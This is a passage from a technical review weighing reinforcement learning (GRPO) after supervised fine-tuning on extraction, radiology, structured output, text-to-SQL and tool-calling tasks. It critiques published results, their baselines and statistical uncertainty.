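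Three samples say little about a group of eight. Suppose the model earns one score 80% of the time and a different score 20% of the time. Three samples would agree in 52% of cases, close to the observed rate, but all eight outputs in a group would agree only 17% of the time. GRPO also sampled at a higher temperature than the evaluation did, which should have produced more variety. (Sagtani and Garg add that groups with nearly equal scores give small advantages, but this wouldn't hold if their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation.)

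RL also gained little without SFT, when there was far more room to improve. The same 60 steps gained 1.6 of the 69.1 available points on the hard tasks, or about 2%. Repeated mistakes left over from SFT can't explain this small gain. The RL training seems to have been too short or too gentle to teach the model much with or without SFT, and Sagtani and Garg call the budget deliberately conservative.

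The model's answers also changed little, with average scores before and after GRPO differing on only 17 of the 200 tasks. Sampling the SFT model again would have changed many of its averages by chance, because its three scores differed from one another on 65 of the unsolved hard tasks. Most likely, both evaluations used the same random seed, and GRPO changed the weights so little that the model mostly wrote the same text again.

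GRPO also seems to have drawn its prompts from the same 1,200 tasks as SFT, and in the Lean experiment, reusing SFT prompts produced almost no gain. New prompts would be easy to produce here because a program generates the tasks.

The demonstrations contained no errors, because the program that wrote each task also supplied its answer. Developers with fewer or less reliable examples would probably have a weaker SFT model, which RL could improve more. The result is therefore good evidence that a short GRPO run adds little after very good SFT, but only weak evidence about longer runs.

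A longer SFT run would also be a useful comparison. The SFT model scored 0.785 on the hard tasks after one epoch in the pilot and 0.828 after two epochs in the full run. That 4.3-point difference is about 20 times GRPO's gain, but the study includes no SFT model trained for three epochs.

### Radiology reports

Gains were larger in an experiment on medical text. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5-Instruct models to read a chest X-ray report and return a JSON array of records. Each record contains a finding, such as pneumonia, its status (present, absent or uncertain), and the supporting quote from the report.

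For the training labels, CheXbert, an existing labelling model, supplied the findings and their status for 22,000 reports, and a 72-billion-parameter language model proposed the quotations. The GRPO reward measures agreement with CheXbert's labels and adds a smaller amount for valid structure. An empty array gets no reward if the report has findings, because otherwise the model could get the structure reward without ever reporting a finding.

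The test labels came from people. The table gives F1 for findings marked as present, before and after GRPO.

| Model size | Same institution and label scheme | Same institution, new label scheme | New institution and label scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 83.0 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 79.9 | 75.2 → 78.1 |
| 1.5B | 83.7 → 84.0 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 79.6 → 81.1 |
| 3B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 79.8 → 81.3 | 82.3 → 84.6 |

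For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.0 points on the first set, 1.5 on the second (95% interval +0.5 to +2.7) and 2.3 on the third (−0.1 to +4.6). On the first set, the model still scored 3.9 points below the 88.1 of CheXbert, the labeller it had learned from, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain the zero gain.

Yu and colleagues conclude that GRPO is an optional refinement that helps mainly under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data. The second test set is an odd example of shift because its reports come from the same collection as the training data, and 62 of its 350 reports are also in the first test set. It differs mainly in its label scheme, which merges some narrow findings into broader ones. Only the third set has reports from another institution, and its interval includes zero. The gain there was positive at all three model sizes, which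 is encouraging, but each size had only one training run and all three used the same 200 reports.

On the third set, the largest model roughly tied with CheXbert after SFT and beat it by 2.0 points after GRPO, with an interval that excludes zero. This doesn't prove that GRPO helped, because the interval for the change from SFT to GRPO includes zero.

The evaluation may also understate how much GRPO improves a single output. Yu and colleagues sampled five outputs per report and kept a finding only if at least three agreed on it. Voting already removes many occasional mistakes, and GRPO often reduces them too by making a model more consistent. RL might therefore help more if a hospital generated only one output per report, but the hospital might prefer to keep the voting and skip RL.

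The reward didn't score the quotations, but they didn't get noticeably worse. A judge model accepted 83.4% of them before GRPO and 82.4% after. On findings that both models reported, the acceptance rates were almost identical.

### Does RL help more on unfamiliar data?

Many researchers think that RL generalises better than SFT, but most of the evidence comes from experiments in which RL replaces SFT. Those experiments don't directly test whether RL after SFT is most useful on unfamiliar data.

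In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), SFT taught Qwen3.5-9B to answer perfectly on the logical relations in its training data but transferred little to others. On 12 relations outside the training data, GRPO raised the model's consistency across equivalent versions of a problem from 60.0% to 83.5%. However, the reported run was the better of two seeds, chosen using those same 12 relations. The paper also cautions that the SFT and GRPO runs had different data and budgets.

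The benefit of RL may disappear when SFT comes first. In *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), a study of models that classify security weaknesses in Python code, applying GRPO directly to the starting model reduced the error score under distribution shift by 25.5%, but applying it to the SFT checkpoint did not improve on the starting model.

SFT can also generalise well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT with suitable data matched or beat RL on unfamiliar tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the amount of data also matters. Even where RL clearly leads, its lead can shrink under distribution shift. In Chaudhry's counting experiments, GRPO's 10.9-point lead over rejection-sampling fine-tuning fell to 3.0 points on a harder, shifted test, with an interval from −2.5 to +8.5.

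The fault-diagnosis study also provides only weak evidence that RL helps more under shift. Its gain was 0.33 points on shifted tasks and 0.22 on hard ones, and although only one of the two intervals excludes zero, they overlap almost completely. The case that RL after SFT has a special benefit on unfamiliar data therefore rests largely on the radiology results, which are a good reason to include shifted data in a test but not to expect a gain there.

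### When SFT can copy a stronger model

SFT has a further advantage if a stronger model can write the training examples. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested models that turn an image, such as a menu, receipt, chart or screenshot, into JSON that follows a given schema. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the training answers.

The starting model was an internal one with 3 billion parameters, already trained on instruction-following data. The table shows the share of outputs that fit the schema, the share of reference fields the model got right, and the share of records with every field right. The last two measures allow small differences in some values.

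| Training | Fits schema (%) | Fields right (%) | Whole record right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| RL on 14,000 examples | 72.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 |
| SFT on the same 14,000 | 81.3 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| SFT on 50,000 others | 85.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| SFT on 50,000, then RL on 14,000 | 86.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |

RL alone raised the schema rate by 13.3 points but the share of correct fields by only 1.5. SFT on the same examples raised the two measures by 22.6 and 9.3 points. After the larger SFT run, RL added 0.8 points to the schema rate and 0.4 to the share of correct fields, while the share of fully correct records fell by 0.2 points. That drop is about four records in a test set of just under 1,800, and Feng and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

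These results suggest that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from a frontier model's answers. A small model that can't read the dense text in a screenshot will rarely produce the right value by chance, while an SFT example supplies it. SFT also teaches the conventions of the test's reference answers, which were produced in a similar way to the SFT examples.

RL training used mirror descent policy optimisation rather than GRPO. It sampled 32 outputs per prompt and compared each output's reward with the average of the others. The reward was the square of the share of reference fields the model got right, reduced by 20% if the JSON didn't fit the schema. Text that wasn't valid JSON scored −0.1. Because the share counted only reference fields, extra invented fields didn't lower the reward unless the schema forbade them.

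Feng and colleagues didn't test what the final 14,000 examples would have added as further SFT. Going from 14,000 to 50,000 examples raised the share of right fields by 1.6 points. If that trend continued, another 14,000 might add 0.3 to 0.6 points, about the same as RL did. (The lower figure assumes that each doubling of the data adds the same amount, and the higher one that each example does.)

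SFT also consistently beat GRPO in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of clause extraction with models of up to 8 billion parameters, although GRPO did improve extraction. An SFT example marks every clause, while the GRPO reward was mostly one F1 score for the whole output. The paper's explanation for the gap is that this score gave little guidance about which clauses were wrong.

### Scores that hardly move

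In some tasks, GRPO changes the scores so little that the measures need checking. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six instruction-tuned models to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages, citing them as [1], [2] and so on. Training consisted of several stages of SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO with groups of four. The reward combined terms for factual consistency and correct citations with several smaller terms.

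GRPO changed the four main scores by at most 0.008 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pandya suggests this may be because the scores were already near their maximum, the KL penalty was too strong, the citation reward was too coarse, or the training was too short.

The first reason fits the citation results, since five of the six models already had a citation F1 of 0.98 in English. It doesn't fit the results for factual consistency, which had a large weight in the reward and plenty of room to improve, yet only rose from 0.096 before GRPO to 0.098 after for the smallest model.

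The sixth model, Llama-3.2-1B, had stopped writing English citations during SFT, and its English citation F1 stayed at zero after GRPO. GRPO couldn't restore the citations because there were no cited answers to reinforce. A short round of SFT on English examples would be a more direct fix.

A model can also get a high citation score when its citations don't depend on the sources. Pandya removed the cited passage from the prompt and checked whether the citation disappeared from the answer. Before training, 76.7% of Mistral-7B's citations disappeared, but none did after SFT or GRPO. The model had learned to write citation markers whether or not the source was there. Its citation F1 was still 0.77, so a reward based on the markers would have done little to correct this.

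In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained four models to reorganise documents in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and tables. Adding GRPO after SFT changed the structure score by no more than 0.0008 in any model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the structure score fell from 0.9660 to 0.9652 and the score for meaning fell from 0.9480 to 0.9467. They nevertheless state that GRPO after SFT consistently improved or better preserved structure.

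Those changes would mean little even if they were all positive, because the score barely measures structure. A language model summarises both the output and the reference, and another model measures how similar the summaries are. A broken table or an unclosed code block might not affect the summary. The four models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 before any training. A parser that counted broken tables and badly nested lists would show much more clearly whether formatting improved.

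The main results table in *FMBench* also leaves out the SFT models. It shows that SFT and GRPO together raised OpenPangu-1B's score for meaning from 0.9300 to 0.9482. A later table shows that SFT alone had reached 0.9601, so GRPO removed more than a third of SFT's gain.

### One result, two comparisons

The same problem can make RL look less effective than it was. In *From Chains to Graphs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning as a graph before answering, with each line linking one step to the next inside fixed tags. Their main result came from a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SFT only. For Llama-3.1-8B, they added GRPO with one reward for following the template and one for the right answer.

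GRPO reportedly improved accuracy on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, by 7.51 points over the base model. The SFT model scored lower than the base model, so GRPO's gain over it was nearly twice as large.

| Test | Starting model | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Change from start | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 49.17 | 42.05 | 56.68 | +7.51 | +14.63 |
| MathQA | 29.39 | 35.03 | 36.25 | +6.86 | +1.22 |
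| MedQA | 55.22 | 60.36 | 59.47 | +4.25 | −0.89 |
| AR-LSAT | 26.96 | 24.68 | 24.35 | −2.61 | −0.33 |
| AIW | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.50 | +0.50 | +3.00 |

On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the final model scored 4.25 points higher than the starting model but slightly lower than the SFT model, so whether it shows a gain depends on which model it is compared with.

On LogiQA, GRPO improved the SFT checkpoint by 14.63 points, but 7.12 of those only recovered what SFT had lost. For a developer deciding whether to use the two-stage recipe, the relevant figure is the remaining 7.51-point gain over the best model available without RL. Even that gain doesn't show that graph reasoning helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't apply GRPO directly to the starting model. They also noticed that the model's reasoning became very short after GRPO and sometimes skipped steps. Neither reward measured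 whether the graph was complete.

LogiQA, the source of the SFT training data, accounts for 83% of GRPO's average gain over SFT across the five tests. The 3-point gain on AIW, a set of 200 short puzzles, amounts to six more correct answers.

### How to check a claimed gain

The right comparison is with the best model the developer had before RL. That may be a different SFT checkpoint from the one RL started from, as in P4IR, or the original model from before SFT if SFT made it worse.

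That model should also get as much extra training as the RL model had. This could be another epoch of SFT, SFT on the prompts reserved for RL, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Matching both the data and the compute as closely as possible helps, because RL often uses fewer reference answers but far more sampled text. None of the six studies of RL after SFT described above includes such a control.

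Repeated training runs matter as much as a large test set, and none of the six studies reports any for the RL stage. Even a few seeds may leave a lot of doubt. If three runs gain 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 points, the average gain is 2.0, but the usual 95% confidence interval for three values runs from −1.7 to +5.7. Reporting every run is better than choosing one, particularly if the choice depends on the test score.

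The test also needs enough items to detect the expected gain. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of a small gain is roughly

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test items and $d$ is the share on which exactly one of the two models is right. If that share is 10%, a test with 200 items needs a gain of about 4.4 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. With 1,000 items, 2 points is enough. A developer can estimate $d$ from a short trial run and choose the size of the final test accordingly.

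The final test set should not be used to choose a checkpoint, reward or seed. After their pilot, Sagtani and Garg stopped drawing firm conclusions from their ordinary test set because they had already seen results on it. A second test set should come from the kind of source the system will be used on, such as another hospital's reports or another company's invoices, which differ from the training data much more than reworded training tasks do.

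Finally, researchers should report validity and accuracy separately, both with and without constrained decoding if the format allows it. In *SO-Bench*, RL after SFT made slightly more records fit the schema, but slightly fewer were completely correct. A single score combining the two could have risen or fallen depending on how it weighted them.

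## Database queries and tool calls

In extraction and formatting tasks, the RL reward mostly compared an output with a reference answer, much as SFT does. For a database query, the verifier can run the query and compare the rows it returns with the expected result, so RL can reward correct queries that differ from the reference query, while SFT would train the model away from them. The gains over the SFT model are often larger here than in extraction and formatting, up to 3.7 points in stage-by-stage comparisons on the BIRD text-to-SQL benchmark. But in several of the same experiments, RL alone matched or beat SFT followed by RL, so it is often unclear whether the SFT stage is needed.

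### Two right queries and a lucky one

Suppose a film database has a table `directors`, with one row per director, and a table `films`, in which each `director_id` points to a row in `directors`. The question is how many directors have made a film since 1980. The reference query is

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT director_id) FROM films WHERE year >= 1980;
```

and the model writes

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM directors
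WHERE id IN (SELECT director_id FROM films WHERE year >= 1980);
```

Both queries count each director once, so they return the same number whatever films the database contains. SFT still penalizes the second one. If the model gives each query a probability of 50%, the SFT loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and it reaches zero only when the model always writes the reference version. A reward based on running the query gives both the same score, so GRPO does not favor either.

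Running a query can also reward a wrong answer:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM films WHERE year >= 1980;
```

This query counts films instead of directors. If no director in the database has made more than one film since 1980, the query still returns the right number and receives the full reward. GRPO then reinforces the error. Running the query on a second copy of the database with different rows would usually expose the error.

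Results from *Progress-SQL* (2026), a text-to-SQL model trained by RL, suggest how often a query returns the right answer by luck. On Spider's development questions, the model scored 86.6% on the original databases but 80.0% on the stricter test-suite measure, which runs each query on several versions of the data. Roughly one in thirteen of the queries that passed on the original databases therefore failed the stricter test.

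A wrong query can most easily match the reference result by luck when the reference query returns no rows, because any query with an impossible condition also returns none. In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found many such reference queries in the BIRD and Spider training data. They removed these, along with queries that took more than five seconds to run. This eliminated about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions and about 1,700 of Spider's.

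### Rewards based on running the query

Rewarding queries according to their results predates large language models. Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) describe in *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* how an earlier system, Seq2SQL, gave a reward of 1 for a correct result, −1 for a valid query with a wrong result and −2 for an invalid query.

Yao and colleagues use almost the same ordering, with a reward of 1 for a query that returns the right result, 0.1 for one that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) adopted this reward unchanged.

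*SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds up four scores, for format, running without an error, returning the right result, and length. Without the length score, a correct query gets 6 points, a query that runs but returns the wrong result gets 0, and one that fails to run or has the wrong format gets −1. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the offset or scale of the rewards, so these scores are equivalent to 1, 0.14 and 0, nearly the same as the rewards Yao and colleagues use.

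The main difference is the length score, which gives correct answers up to 1.5 extra points, partly for longer reasoning. When every query in a group is correct, only the length score still varies, and dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences full weight. The model can therefore keep learning to write more on questions it already answers correctly.

The length score also makes the test of each component harder to interpret. Removing the reward for a correct result lowered accuracy on BIRD by only 0.7 points, less than removing any other component. Because only correct answers earn the length score, training still rewarded correctness after this removal, so the small drop does not show that correctness is unimportant.

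*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei et al., 2025) gives partial credit to wrong queries. Its reward combines the query's result with a language model's judgment, a syntax check, a layout check, and two scores for overlap with the reference query, one for tables and columns and one for pairs of adjacent tokens. The overlap scores partly restore SFT's preference for the reference. In the film example, the model's query uses a table that the reference doesn't, so it would score lower even though the two queries are equivalent.

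Partial credit still helped in Yao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BIRD was 62.3% when the reward depended only on the result and 64.0% with the full reward. The difference is about 26 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions, based on one run with each reward. The researchers also tried finer-grained rewards and report, without giving figures, that these made the model "lazy", so it settled for easy partial points.

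### SFT and RL on BIRD

Four of these studies trained the same instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Yao et al. and Ma et al. also applied RL to OmniSQL-7B, a version of the Qwen coding model that other researchers had already trained with SFT on 2.5 million synthetic questions. The table shows the percentage of BIRD development questions for which the query returned the right result.

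| Study and SFT data | Starting model | SFT alone | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, OmniSQL | 50.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, OmniSQL | 58.2 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, 200,000 synthetic examples | 58.2 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Gajjar and colleagues, the model's own right queries | 52.0 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Pourreza and colleagues, BIRD with reasoning | 58.7 | 62.8 | 64.0 | – |

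Scores are comparable only within a row. The untrained model's score ranges from 50.9% to 58.7% because Ma and colleagues appear to take a vote among eight queries, and Pourreza and colleagues first use Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove irrelevant parts of the database description.

RL after SFT scored 0.5 to 3.7 points higher than SFT alone in all four rows that report both. RL alone scored higher than SFT followed by RL in two of those rows and lower in the two that used OmniSQL. Pourreza and colleagues didn't apply RL to their SFT models, so their study can't show what RL adds after SFT.

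Yao and colleagues list Think2SQL at 56.1% after both SFT on 9,000 examples and RL, but give no score for SFT alone. *Progress-SQL* starts RL directly from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and reaches 62.6%, in line with the other results for RL alone.

The two OmniSQL rows are the most informative pair because both teams ran GRPO on the same SFT model. With a vote among eight queries, OmniSQL scored 66.1% before GRPO. GRPO raised the score to 69.4% in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but only to 66.6% in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

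The choice of RL questions probably explains much of that difference. Yao and colleagues used BIRD's training questions, while Ma and colleagues used 5,000 questions from the synthetic collection already used for OmniSQL's SFT. In the Lean experiment, reusing SFT prompts for RL produced almost no gain. The two recipes also differ in group size and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing SFT data.

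The larger gain may come partly from practice on questions that resemble the test. RL on BIRD questions barely changed OmniSQL's score on Spider's test set, which went from 87.9% to 87.8%. Further SFT on the same BIRD questions might also have produced some of the gain, but the published results don't include that control.

With more training data and a better prompt, Yao and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 68.9% on BIRD, 5.0 points above OmniSQL. Its average over six benchmarks rose by 2.8 points. At 32 billion parameters, the gain on BIRD was 6.0 points, but 2.6 of those came from replacing the team's own prompt with one adapted from OmniSQL's. An SFT model can do badly with an unfamiliar prompt, so a fair comparison tests it with the prompt used in its training.

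Adding RL questions helped only when the model could sometimes answer them. Yao and colleagues added synthetic questions to the training set of a 14-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.9% to 64.6%. They then kept only the questions that an earlier trained model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. The small text-to-SQL run on filtered questions showed that such a filter doesn't guarantee a gain.

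### Scoring a tool call

A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments. Suppose the right call for a calendar request is

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "parameters": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-03-04", "minutes": 30}}
```

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit for each part of the call. For a single call, their correctness reward is

$$R = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{2 + n} - 3$$

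where $r_{\text{name}}$ is 1 if the tool is right, $r_{\text{param}}$ is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of argument names, $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of arguments with the right value, and $n$ is the number of arguments in the reference. The reward runs from −3 to 3, and a correct layout adds 1 point.

If the model writes 180 minutes instead of 30, the three parts are 1, 1 and 2, and the reward is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. If it leaves out the duration, the parts are 1, 2/3 and 2, and the reward is 1.4.

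*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives both of those calls a reward of 0, because the reward is 1 only if the layout, the tool and every argument are right.

Neither reward depends on the order of the arguments, which is an advantage over SFT. But neither runs the tool, so a title of "Review of budget" would count as wrong, as would a different tool that achieved the same thing. Both rewards therefore accept fewer alternative answers than a reward that runs an SQL query.

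The two teams found opposite effects of partial credit. In the NVIDIA-led experiments by Zhang and colleagues, giving 0.2 points each for the layout and the right tool name lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.8% to 82.6%. For Qian and colleagues, switching to all-or-nothing scoring of the tool call lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 1.6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 8.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

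Model size may explain the disagreement, since a weaker model gets a whole call right less often and so benefits more from partial credit. But the smallest Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation well. All-or-nothing scoring hardly changed how well it wrote calls in the benchmark's synthetic tests (76.4%, compared with 78.0%). It mainly hurt the model's ability to recognise when no available tool was suitable, where its score fell from 56.4% to 12.2%.

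### RL alone against SFT followed by RL

Qian and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with 4,000 tool-use examples. They compared SFT on all 4,000, SFT on a selected 400, GRPO on all 4,000, and GRPO after SFT on the 400. The table shows overall accuracy in percent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and on API-Bank, a smaller benchmark of tool use in conversations.

| Benchmark and model | Starting model | SFT on 400 | SFT on 4,000 | RL alone | SFT on 400, then RL |
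|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.2 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| BFCL, Qwen 3B | 33.0 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| BFCL, Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 39.3 |
| BFCL, Llama 3B | 22.1 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 |
| API-Bank, Qwen 1.5B | 30.7 | 53.6 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| API-Bank, Qwen 3B | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| API-Bank, Qwen 7B | 62.5 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
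| API-Bank, Llama 3B | 40.5 | 52.8 | 43.9 | 59.1 | 56.8 |

RL alone beat SFT followed by RL in all eight comparisons, by 1.6 to 19.1 points. In the knowledge-editing and corrupted-SFT experiments, by contrast, doing SFT first always helped. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower on both benchmarks after SFT followed by RL than it did before either.

One row of SFT scores is probably a mistake. The paper reports identical BFCL scores for the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models after SFT on 400 examples, except in one category. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores after RL are similar to these, but the smaller model's aren't, so the error is more likely in the smaller model's SFT scores. Its apparent gain of 12.3 points from RL after SFT is therefore unreliable.

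Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They used 5,518 examples, with reasoning distilled from another model, and tested on the single-step parts of BFCL. RL alone scored 83.24% when trained on all the examples and 83.01% when trained on half. SFT on all the examples scored 82.71%, and SFT on half followed by RL on the other half scored 83.17%. RL alone on all the examples beat the two-stage recipe by only 0.07 points, which is effectively a tie, so the paper's claim that RL alone performed best overstates the difference.

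### Why SFT can get in the way

These experiments can start directly with RL because the models can already produce roughly the right output. Most were instruction-tuned, and coding models have been trained on a great deal of SQL. The instruction tuning may matter less than the exposure to SQL. When Yao and colleagues ran GRPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the models scored 64.4% and 64.9% on BIRD, respectively. QwQ-32B, a model trained for mathematics and general reasoning, reached only 55.2% after RL, having started more than 10 points behind the instruction-tuned coder.

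Familiarity with the format explains why SFT may be unnecessary, but not why it would do harm. A common suspicion is that copying another model's reasoning causes the harm. Gajjar and colleagues have the most direct evidence. SFT on about 5,000 verified solutions by QwQ-32B lowered their model's accuracy on BIRD from 52.0% to 46.0%, while SFT on 36,356 correct queries that the model had written itself raised it to 57.3%. But the second dataset was also about seven times as large, so the source of the examples wasn't the only difference.

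Other results count against a general rule. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SFT with distilled reasoning scored 82.7%, slightly higher than the 81.5% for SFT on the tool calls alone. OmniSQL, which was trained on a huge number of synthetic examples, was a better starting point for RL than the original model.

SFT can also do harm when the examples don't come from another model. Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by SFT on BIRD's reference queries. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on BIRD but fell from 77.9% to 68.1% on Spider. On a version of Spider that replaces words in the questions with synonyms, it fell by 14.3 points. RL alone on the same BIRD data slightly improved both Spider scores. Narrow SFT data therefore seems to explain the harm better than the use of another model's outputs does, and OmniSQL's success with a very broad collection fits this explanation.

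SFT may also leave the model with too little variety for GRPO to learn from. None of these studies reports entropy or the share of mixed groups for its SFT model, so the evidence is indirect. Voting among eight queries raises OmniSQL's accuracy on BIRD from 63.9% to 66.1%, which suggests that it doesn't lack variety, because voting can help only if the queries differ. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, models that began with SFT earned higher rewards during RL than those that didn't, but scored lower on the benchmarks. That looks like overfitting, though rewards near the maximum would also leave GRPO with little to learn from.

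SFT harmed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in a more specific way. Before training, the model correctly declined to call a tool in 62.7% of the cases where none was suitable. After SFT on 400 examples, it declined in only 8.1%, and GRPO then raised this to 14.2%. RL without SFT raised the original rate to 76.7%. Qian and colleagues note that the training data didn't explicitly include this skill, so little in the GRPO training would have restored it after SFT.

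The same habit hurt the model on Bamboogle, a set of questions it could research with a search tool. Before training, the model answered 69.6% correctly with an average of 1.4 searches. After SFT and RL, it answered 29.6% correctly with an average of 3.7. Testing the model on unsuitable requests between SFT and RL would have revealed the problem.

Gajjar and colleagues also report that SFT before RL lowered the score, but their evidence is weaker. On BIRD, RL alone reached 60.0%, while SFT on the model's own queries followed by RL reached 58.0%. Gradually reducing the KL penalty had raised the RL-only score from 58.4% to 60.0%, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the two-stage run used the same schedule. If it didn't, the comparable RL-only score is 58.4%, a difference of only 0.4 points.

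### Tool tasks that need SFT

Qian et al. and Zhang et al. split longer conversations into single steps, each with its own reference tool call. This makes RL much easier to start, because the model can earn a reward without completing the whole task.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested RL on whole multi-turn tasks in which the model should try ordinary tools before riskier ones. When GRPO started directly from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reward fell almost to zero and stayed there, but after SFT it rose steadily to near its maximum. According to the paper, the model without SFT couldn't write valid calls or find successful sequences of actions. This can't fully explain the result, because the reward was above zero before it fell, so instability probably contributed. Either way, a model that already reasons and follows instructions may still need SFT for long tasks.

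*ToolRLA* (2026) starts with SFT for a similar reason. It first ran every SFT example in a test environment and discarded the 18% that had invented tool names or malformed arguments.

RL alone can also teach a model to avoid a tool. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), a model can request high-resolution crops of an image, and the reward combines answer quality with a penalty for each crop. With GRPO alone, the model barely used the tool and became less accurate. If a model uses a tool badly at first, each call adds a penalty without improving the answer, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to stop calling the tool. SFT taught the model to use crops, but the model requested too many and overfitted to the training data. GRPO after SFT corrected much of this. Wang and colleagues also found that skipping SFT lowered performance on visual tasks that use tools.

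More tool use in the SFT examples doesn't necessarily help. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same RL recipe to three SFT models, trained on examples with few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls. All three reached about the same training accuracy but used tools very differently. After RL, the model trained on few calls did about equally well with and without its tools, while the other two did worse with them. Testing each model with its tools switched off revealed that the tools weren't helping, which training accuracy would not have shown.

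### How much RL adds to the SFT model

For text-to-SQL, the stage-by-stage gains over the SFT model on 1,534 BIRD questions were 0.5, 0.7, 2.2 and 3.7 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, a gain has to exceed about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from zero. If that share is 20%, the threshold is about 2.2 points. Only the 3.7-point gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs.

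The 2.2-point gain on BIRD came after SFT on 200,000 synthetic examples had lowered the model's score, so the final model was only 1.0 point better than the model before SFT. On Spider's test set, the same RL stage added 3.1 points to that SFT model, but the two RL runs on OmniSQL lowered OmniSQL's score by 0.1 and 0.2 points. The evidence therefore supports RL after SFT in text-to-SQL mainly when the RL questions are new to the model and resemble the questions it will get in use. Under those conditions, a gain of 2 to 4 points is a reasonable hope.

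Two experiments on single-step tool calls come close to giving SFT and RL the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that using the second half of the examples for RL instead of more SFT added 0.5 points. Qian and colleagues found that SFT on 400 examples followed by RL beat SFT on all 4,000 by 7.0 to 14.2 points on API-Bank. On BFCL, the difference ranged from −1.6 to +4.5 points.

In both studies, RL alone did as well as or better than SFT followed by RL, so these gains are stronger evidence for RL than for combining the two. A developer whose instruction-tuned model already writes valid calls should therefore also test RL alone, even when a good SFT model is available. There is good reason to keep SFT for multi-turn tasks, but the evidence that RL then helps is mostly rising training rewards and fewer unnecessary calls, which don't show how much RL improves accuracy.
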